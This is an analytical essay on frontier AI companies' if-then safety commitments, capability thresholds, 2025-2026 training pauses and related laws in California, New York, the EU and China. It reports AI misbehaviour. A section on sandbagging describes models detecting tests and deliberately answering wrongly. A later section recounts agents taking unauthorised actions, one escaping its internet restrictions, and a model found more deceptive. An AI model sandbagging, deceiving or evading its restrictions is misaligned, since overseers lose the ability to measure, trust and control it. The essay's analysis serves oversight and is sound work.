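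Many frameworks are also tentative about what happens next. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. In a typical example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company tailors its protections to each model "as appropriate, to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels". It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken this promise, since the company decides what is appropriate and which levels are acceptable.

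The scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company that made detailed promises and broke them would score well, and one with good private practices but a sparse framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without reporting the test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. They also checked only whether a framework had a threshold, and didn't judge whether the threshold was in the right place. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of a policy that it has since replaced.

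Meta scored 21 percent in this study and Google DeepMind 20, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch looks at wider safety practices as well as written commitments, so both results can be right. The study is most useful to drafters as a guide to what existing commitments leave out.

Drafters can start from METR's (2025) public-domain template, which has headings for matters such as when the developer expects to reach higher levels of risk and how well its protections work. It is harder to fill in the template with statements that could turn out to be false. The next table does this for the biological example, using the invented numbers from the calculations above.

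| Part of the commitment | Wording in use | A firmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (OpenAI) | With the model, novices complete the harmless laboratory task at least 25 percent of the time |
| Estimating the risk | "Where appropriate and practicable" (OpenAI) | Run the question test on every new model and at least every three months; if it can't rule out the threshold, run a trial with 200 novices in each group |
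| Safety margin | "Appropriate safety margins" (OpenAI) | Act unless the trial's whole confidence interval is below 25 percent, with a further allowance for growth before the next test |
| Safeguards | "As appropriate" (OpenAI) | At a success rate of 40 percent, outside testers must find that safeguards stop at least 90 percent of attempts; the required share rises with the success rate |
| Delay | "May consider" (Stelling and colleagues, quoting several companies) | Do not release the model or train it further until the outside testers have confirmed the result |

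Some of these numbers would be wrong, and firm wording could oblige a developer to spend months on a trial that experts no longer considered informative. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. A drafter can let the developer change a number, provided that it publishes the change and the reason before it starts testing the next model. If the developer could change the threshold after seeing the results, it could find a reason to say that its model hadn't crossed it.

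## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed, and acting on it

Even when a commitment is carefully worded, someone has to decide whether a particular model has met its condition. If they act too early, the developer pays for safeguards or delays a useful model unnecessarily, and if they act too late, a dangerous model is open to misuse or theft.

Leaving a dangerous model unprotected and adding safeguards to a safe one rarely do equal harm, so a developer shouldn't always wait to act until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Suppose that an unprotected dangerous model would do harm equal to 20 times the cost of the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. The safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above one in 20. A pause in development that prevented the same harm but cost ten times as much as the safeguards would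 be worthwhile only if that chance were above one in two.

Test results often fall between those two levels. Suppose testers initially think a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Their question test flags 90 percent of dangerous models but also 30 percent of harmless ones, because the questions are easier than the real task. If the test flags the model, that chance rises to 43 percent, which justifies safeguards but not a pause. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to about 3 percent, and the developer needs neither.

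### Models that recognise tests

This calculation assumes that the test measures the model's full capability. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". If sandbagging reduces the share of dangerous models that the test flags from 90 to 60 percent, a clean result leaves a 12.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The developer should then add the safeguards whatever the test finds.

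By 2025, researchers had found that leading models could often tell test conversations from ordinary use. In experiments that gave models a reason to do badly, such as a warning that a high score would lead to restrictions, some gave wrong answers on purpose. The experiments were artificial, so they are better evidence that models can do this than that they do it in real capability evaluations.

In 2026, developers still took seriously the possibility that models were hiding capabilities. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. But among the limitations of its case, it lists that models might be hiding more, and recognising tests more often, than it believes.

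Testers can make sandbagging harder by retraining a copy of the model on the task, which tends to bring out abilities it wasn't showing. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. This works less well if training has made the model less likely to write such things down, as happened with shortcuts in Google's small training run.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

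In May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, it got an ambiguous result from a small trial in which people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model, people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. The model clearly helped them write better plans, but they would still have to carry out a plan to acquire a weapon.

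Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed its biological threshold, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. The policy then in force required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. On 22 May it released Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. A later version of the policy lists these protections, which include automated filters, exemptions from the filters for trusted users only, a continual search for jailbreaks, and tighter security for the weights.

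OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice with a biological weapon, it treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It switched on the matching safeguards, including training the agent to refuse harmful requests, automatically monitoring conversations, and acting against accounts that broke the rules.

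Both decisions make sense given the figures above. Filters that sometimes block a legitimate biologist are a small drawback if there is a real chance that the model is dangerous. But both companies had the safeguards ready and could release their products with them, so neither faced the hardest part of an if-then commitment, which is holding back a product because its safeguards aren't ready.

### A threshold met before any model had met it

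Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is harder to assess. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, other dangerous abilities will arrive sooner, leaving developers less time to prepare.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the current threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will produce even greater acceleration.

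Anthropic has to judge whether AI progress has accelerated by looking at how quickly successive models have improved, because nobody can measure this by putting questions to a model. By the time a faster trend appears, the research behind those models is already finished. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

METR, which had access to unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. At that rate, two years of progress take about 12 months and six days. Even so, most of the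 relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

Anthropic changed its assessment that autumn, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it filed another amendment, which said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

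Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two documents are consistent because the card assesses one model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it observes or expects.

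Acting on expectations is a sensible way to avoid being late, but it makes the decision hard to check. METR could examine acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR also reported that it couldn't pass on forecasts for future models because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic made the redactions on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster.

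Anthropic's immediate action was limited. It was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Its policy also contains plans for this threshold, including ambitious security research, more systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of important AI development work. AI systems would search these logs for signs of trouble.

Anthropic had already made progress on one of these plans. It wanted its internal search to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed a version of this goal, for its filters on chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, almost three months early. None of the plans required Anthropic to stop training.

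### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's unilateral promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls that promise a "binary trigger".

Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would set the pace and that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

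Anthropic's new policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than Anthropic plans to take itself. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a model or stealing its weights. The argument should cover teams backed by the most powerful states and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.

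Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own. In November it declared that it had met a threshold at which it recommends that developers have certain protections, but it has not committed to having those protections itself.

Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also sets itself public safety goals and grades its own progress, but these goals are "not hard commitments". For example, it published a goal on jailbreaks in February with a deadline of January 2027, and outsiders could later read how it judged the result.

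Critics object that collecting and publishing information about risks does nothing to prevent a company from training the next model. The Risk Reports may show that the danger is growing, but the policy no longer specifies a level at which Anthropic has to stop.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that companies have options between an open-ended pause and no pause. A company could pause on its own terms, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if its competitors didn't follow. It would keep its researchers and lose only a limited part of its lead. This is a good reply to Anthropic's argument, which is much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of several weeks.

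Irving also doubts that companies will keep promises that depend on what others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which companies tend not to do. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors has this problem, because Anthropic can't see inside their training programmes and so may never be confident enough for the promise to apply.

### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

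Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. It dates version 3.2 to 29 April, version 3.3 to 26 May and version 3.4 to 8 July. The August Risk Report lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. It also lists changes to the reports, such as the dates they cover and how much Anthropic may redact.

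Version 3.0 set the research threshold at the point where Anthropic determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The later wording compares the pace of progress across models with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

The new baseline could make the threshold harder to reach. If progress without AI's help had sped up to 1.5 times its 2018 to 2024 average, doubling it would require three times that average. But the new wording also makes an early decision easier, because it lets Anthropic act on a doubling it only expects. Anthropic did so in November.

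The weapons threshold became stricter in at least one respect. Version 3.0 covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas version 3.4 covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic therefore did not loosen every threshold as its models approached it.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work several times in 2026, even though Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI acted first, slowing work on its Astra model in early August because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed work on a model because of its cyber capabilities.

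OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. Many other Astra and cyber-related projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

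Anthropic paused some training that summer after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

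On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its latest generation of models. It considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but decided to abandon that training run and start a new one.

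OpenAI also cancelled a release that month. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

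On 30 November both companies described delays, but press accounts differed on what had stopped. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of new models, as did Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead reported a delay to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

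Lotz's account matches the company's own text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company decided it needed a higher standard of alignment and security to train its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore delayed pre-training of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In it, he rules out a safety or security incident as the cause and doesn't mention a halt to releases. Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

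OpenAI's delay was older, dating from September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) quotes it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, was referring to this pause when he reported that OpenAI had taken "a similar step with its next flagship model", though the wording sounds like a new one. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that TechCrunch had asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in force.

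The next table gives the apparent cause of each step and the part that a published capability threshold played in it.

| Step | What prompted it | Part played by a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards, May 2025 | Tests could no longer rule out a dangerous ability | The policy required safeguards in this situation |
| OpenAI adds safeguards, July 2025 | A possible dangerous ability, without definitive evidence | The framework set the safeguards; OpenAI chose to apply them as a precaution |
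| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Its assessment of the model's hacking ability | The framework had a matching threshold, but OpenAI announced that Astra had met it only on 1 September |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions during tests | None apparent |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing, September 2026 | An agent's escape from its restrictions | None apparent |
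| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | None apparent; the model missed a company standard for behaviour |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | A new, higher standard for alignment and security | None that required a delay, although Anthropic had declared its research threshold met that month |

Written thresholds worked best when the response was to add safeguards that the company had already prepared. Most of the pauses came from decisions made at the time, usually after a model had misbehaved. Drafters could therefore add incidents to the list of triggers. Whether an agent has got out of its test environment is much less open to argument than whether a model gives novices "significant" help. Anthropic's return criteria for reassigned teams are also worth copying, because a commitment to pause needs a rule for ending the pause.

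### A cheap promise with a large bill

A company can gain from an if-then commitment years before it has to pay for it. Suppose a young company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will ever have to pause, and that a pause would cost $100 million. The expected cost of the promise is then $10 million. If the company has grown tenfold by the time the condition is met, the pause costs $1 billion, which is 100 times the expected cost when the company made the promise.

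The benefits of a promise to pause come much sooner. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Such a promise could attract people like them from the day it was published, long before any model neared a threshold.

Karnofsky likes that sceptics can sign if-then commitments too, but this also makes a signature weak evidence that the signer will accept the expense of keeping the commitment. Checklists have less of this problem. A provider that has to write thousands of test questions next month will complain about the cost while the rule is still a draft.

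A company can usually rewrite its safety commitments when they are about to take effect. Anthropic put version 2.2 of its policy into effect eight days before it released Opus 4. That version reduced the range of insiders that the required security had to protect the model's weights from. Nine months later, the company removed its unilateral promise to pause. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework about two weeks before it declared that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. The timing doesn't prove that either company was trying to avoid a duty, but an outsider can't easily rule it out.

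Some of the newer promises are even easier to reinterpret. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Neither promise includes a test that outsiders could use to tell when it was time to stop.

Companies sometimes act even when it puts them at a disadvantage. No published rule forced Anthropic to give up six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

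It is hard to judge from outside how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose on news of the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but argues that six weeks is very little compared with the many years of slower development needed to make the risks very small.

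### When a company should change its threshold

The best defence of rewriting the thresholds is that the first ones were guesses, and it would be foolish to keep a bad one just because it dates from 2023. For example, Anthropic's research threshold originally tested whether one model could double the pace of progress. That test might have missed the danger, because several models and many researchers may contribute to faster progress. Changing it to cover the company's overall rate of progress was an improvement.

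This defence works for changes that come from learning more about the danger. It doesn't cover Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because the company's main reason was what competitors might do, and it already had competitors when it made the promise. The promise may have been a mistake that Anthropic was right to withdraw, but anyone who relied on it would have been better off if it had included the exception for competitors from the start.

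A developer can make honest corrections easier to recognise by reporting its results against both the old and the new threshold for a year after each change. If Anthropic reported its rate of progress against the 2018 to 2024 baseline as well as the current one, readers could see whether the new wording had hastened or delayed its decision. An outside reviewer such as METR could check the unpublished figures, if the company didn't redact the ones needed to tell.

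## How laws and national frameworks combine fixed duties with capability triggers

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union leave developers to write their own if-then commitments, and add fixed duties to publish, review and report. This means a developer can still change its own capability threshold. Putting the threshold into a statute would prevent that, but legislators would then have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is "meaningful", which the companies' own specialists haven't managed to express as a number, and amend the statute whenever the tests improved.

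### Laws that hold a company to its own thresholds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These include "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, and applying mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments. The statute itself sets no capability threshold and prescribes no safeguard.

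The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be.

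An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall well below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is meant for much larger disasters. A company that designed its thresholds for larger disasters has to check whether they also cover smaller ones.

The Californian definition also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answer. Google DeepMind's 2024 comparison with "other means" might have allowed that excuse.

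Most of the remaining duties are fixed. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A large developer that released a model without publishing its test results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law as well as its own promise. Every large developer must also review its framework at least once a year and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

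Every frontier developer, large or not, has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadlines are fixed, but the term is defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that got past its internet restrictions in September 2026 apparently hurt nobody, so the duty to report it would depend on whether it had deceived anyone and how much risk that revealed.

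A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. But Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company whose framework states that it "may consider" a pause complies even if it considers one briefly and then carries on. If the framework instead commits the company to stop training when novices complete 25 percent of a laboratory task, anyone can tell whether it has complied. This second commitment is better but carries more legal risk, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the company to use wording like the first.

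The law partly counters this by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken a commitment without disclosing the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell an honest correction from a retreat. However, within those 30 days a company could change a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and only then explain the change. A stricter clause would require the explanation before the change takes effect.

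New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, has the same basic design. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks that "describe in detail" how they will test for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and which safeguards and procedures they will use. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. The words "in detail" give officials some basis for rejecting a vague framework.

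The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that current models haven't reached, and developers must estimate when they might build a model that surpasses their highest tier. The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with those duties, and developers that don't sign must show equivalent compliance by other means.

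Requiring a tier that the developer's models haven't reached keeps a framework from going out of date. Suppose a developer has three tiers for hacking ability, and its newest model reaches the third. The developer must then describe a fourth, before anyone has seen a model with that ability, rather than apply the third tier's safeguards to every later model. It could still set the fourth tier so high that no model would reach it for many years. But it must also estimate when it will reach that tier, which makes such a choice easier to spot. A company that gives a date of 2040 will have to defend it.

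| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | In effect since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act |
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, with at least one tier not yet reached |
| Fixed deadlines for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
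| What depends on capability | The safeguards in the developer's own framework | The safeguards in the developer's own framework | The safeguards the developer attaches to each tier |

Congress could override the two state laws. President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues think that generally only an act of Congress could displace such laws. The matter was still unsettled at the end of November 2026, when Dario Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it "hotly debated" and argued that any federal law should set minimum requirements that states may add to.

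### Training compute as a trigger

SB 53 has a numerical trigger based on how much computation went into training a model, not on what the model can do. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

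A developer can work out before training starts whether its model will reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, because it knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and spends 40 percent of its time on useful work, reaching the threshold would take about 7,900 years on one chip, or a little over three months on 30,000. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the length of the booking could check the answer.

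The biological threshold is harder to check than the compute threshold, because the developer might need a trial with 400 novices to learn whether a model has crossed it, and experts could still disagree about the result. The Californian legislature evidently values this difference. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it has to consider three criteria on which compute does well: how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

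Its connection with danger is much looser, partly because developers learn to do more with less computing. Suppose that each year they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 could then have an equally able successor in 2027 that took about 2.2 × 10^25, less than a quarter of the Californian threshold. The law would count only the older model as a frontier model, even though the newer one could do just as much harm.

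The definition also counts only the computing used in training, so it leaves out better tools and the extra computing a model may use to work through a problem after its release. It covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so a specialised model for designing proteins or viruses could fall outside it however much computing its training used.

The law also doesn't seem to cover a person who downloads a frontier model's weights and trains away its refusals. It defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and this sort of retraining takes a tiny fraction of the original amount. The legislature foresaw part of the problem. According to AGORA's text, it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

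The duty to have a framework also depends on revenue, because it applies only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world and have no legal duty to write capability thresholds. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model on release. The revenue test spares small companies the expense of a framework, but revenue is an even weaker indicator than compute of what a model can do.

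The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on these definitions by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that, but it cannot change the definitions itself. If METR's trend continues, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold between reviews.

A crude trigger does little damage if the duty attached to it is light. Suppose 20 new models exceed the compute threshold and two of them are dangerous. If the law requires $5 million of tests and reports per model, developers will spend $90 million on the 18 harmless models. If it requires $100 million of safeguards per model, they will waste $1.8 billion. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need safeguards, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

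The EU Code applies the same idea within a single model's development. It calls for lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which the developer can define by training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. A developer might promise to run its quick question test each time training compute doubles and again before its own staff get access. These events are easy to notice, and each may mark a change in the model's abilities or in how many people can use them, even though none is dangerous in itself.

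### China's risk grades and red lines

China has adopted parts of this approach in guidance and voluntary documents, though its best-known rules, including GB/T 45654-2025, have no capability trigger. TC260 and the national computer emergency team published the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework covers the risks that AI could help spread biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and that people could lose control of it. The 2025 version added "prevent loss of control" to its governing principles and called for more agreement on tackling that risk together.

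The framework also introduced a system for grading risks by the setting in which people use the AI, the scale of use, and the system's level of intelligence. Only the last concerns capability. A modest model that helps run a power grid could get a high grade because of where it is used, and a highly capable one in a closed laboratory could get a high grade because of what it can do. This seems sensible, since both may need attention, but they need different kinds, and a single grade would not show which kind. A drafter turning the grades into duties would do better to keep the three scores separate.

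A grade also has no effect until someone attaches a duty to it. Zhang and colleagues describe the grading system as a way to inform future regulation, so it defines possible triggers without yet specifying the duties that would follow.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. It combines fixed duties with capability triggers. Its "yellow lines" are early-warning indicators, and its "red lines" mark risks it classifies as unacceptable. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should strengthen its protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The framework includes detailed thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control.

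The yellow line is a safety margin that gives the developer something to do while the dangerous ability is still some way off. With only one threshold, a developer would not learn that it needs safeguards until it already needed them. The framework also recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training it, based on the regular pattern by which performance tends to improve with more computing and data. A forecast that the next model will pass a yellow line would give the developer even more time to prepare.

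The lines are less well worded. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Read literally, this covers any model that explains a textbook a little more clearly, so the developer still has to decide how much lowering is too much. The framework pairs this line with two published sets of biology questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A good score on these is a reason to run harder tests, so they suit a yellow line better than a red one. The framework also says only that restrictions "can" follow, which leaves the developer free to continue.

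Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too, but mostly without triggers. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. They promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", to keep testing throughout a model's life, and to deal promptly with vulnerabilities. These process-based duties apply to every model. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments the same year had to say at what level a risk would become intolerable, but the Chinese text, as Zhang and colleagues quote it, contains no such requirement. A July 2025 update, which five more companies signed, added a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields".

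Chinese institutions can measure dangerous abilities. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute affiliated with the government, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code out of a model. An if-then commitment on hacking would require answering a similar question, and none of the 31 risks in the national standard comes nearly as close to it.

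### If-then policies and emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues think China could go further by building if-then commitments into its existing emergency system. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. A national plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents as hazards alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in September 2025 TC260 issued guidance that applies the four phases to generative AI services.

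The proposal concerns the first two phases, preparation and monitoring. A developer would first announce how it will test its models, which abilities will trigger a stronger response, and what security it will add at each level. It would then run those tests at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make both the tests and the policies compulsory for frontier developers.

TC260's guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but these describe events that are already under way, such as a cyberattack or tampering with a model. If a stolen model has helped someone make a pathogen, officials will be able to do little in the response phase, because nobody can recall the weights. A capability threshold would let them act on the model before there was an incident to classify. It would also use terms familiar to Chinese ministries, and a regulator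 is more likely to adopt a duty that fits its existing plans than one that needs new administrative systems.

Capability triggers suit prevention better than monitoring. A flood authority that orders an evacuation when a river reaches eight metres has to read the gauge constantly, because the river rises on its own. The authority also knows from past floods which streets are under water at that height. A model's abilities grow mainly when its developer trains it or gives it better tools, so the developer can test before each such step and call it off. But there are no past catastrophes from which to learn what level of ability is dangerous.

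Contrary to another claim by Zhang and colleagues, tests at set intervals would not provide "a real-time indicator of catastrophic risk". A developer that tests every six months gets two readings a year, and its models can improve a great deal in between. Its tests also wouldn't show what other people were doing with a model whose weights had leaked or been published. To find that out, officials would still need to look for signs of misuse, for example through the automated monitoring of a service's inputs and outputs that TC260's guidance recommends.

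Their comparison with fire safety is a good argument for acting early, but it would support a fixed list of basic protections for every frontier model at least as well as it supports a trigger. They compare preparedness measures to building codes that stop fires from starting, and contrast them with fire escapes. Much of a building code is a compliance checklist. The builder has to use fire-resistant materials from the beginning, even without evidence that the particular building is likely to burn.

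The filing that providers complete before launching a public service in China is the obvious place to ask for an if-then policy, but it comes after the developer has trained the model and stored its weights, and staff may already have used the model for months. A company that kept its strongest model for internal use would have no public service to file. China would need a duty that begins earlier, such as the requirement in California's SB 53 that frameworks also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company.

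The 90 percent qualified rate in GB/T 45654-2025 measures how a model answers, not what it is able to do. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to read the standard's numerical limits as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards. The standard does show that Chinese drafters will commit to numbers, which Californian and European drafters have avoided where capability is concerned.

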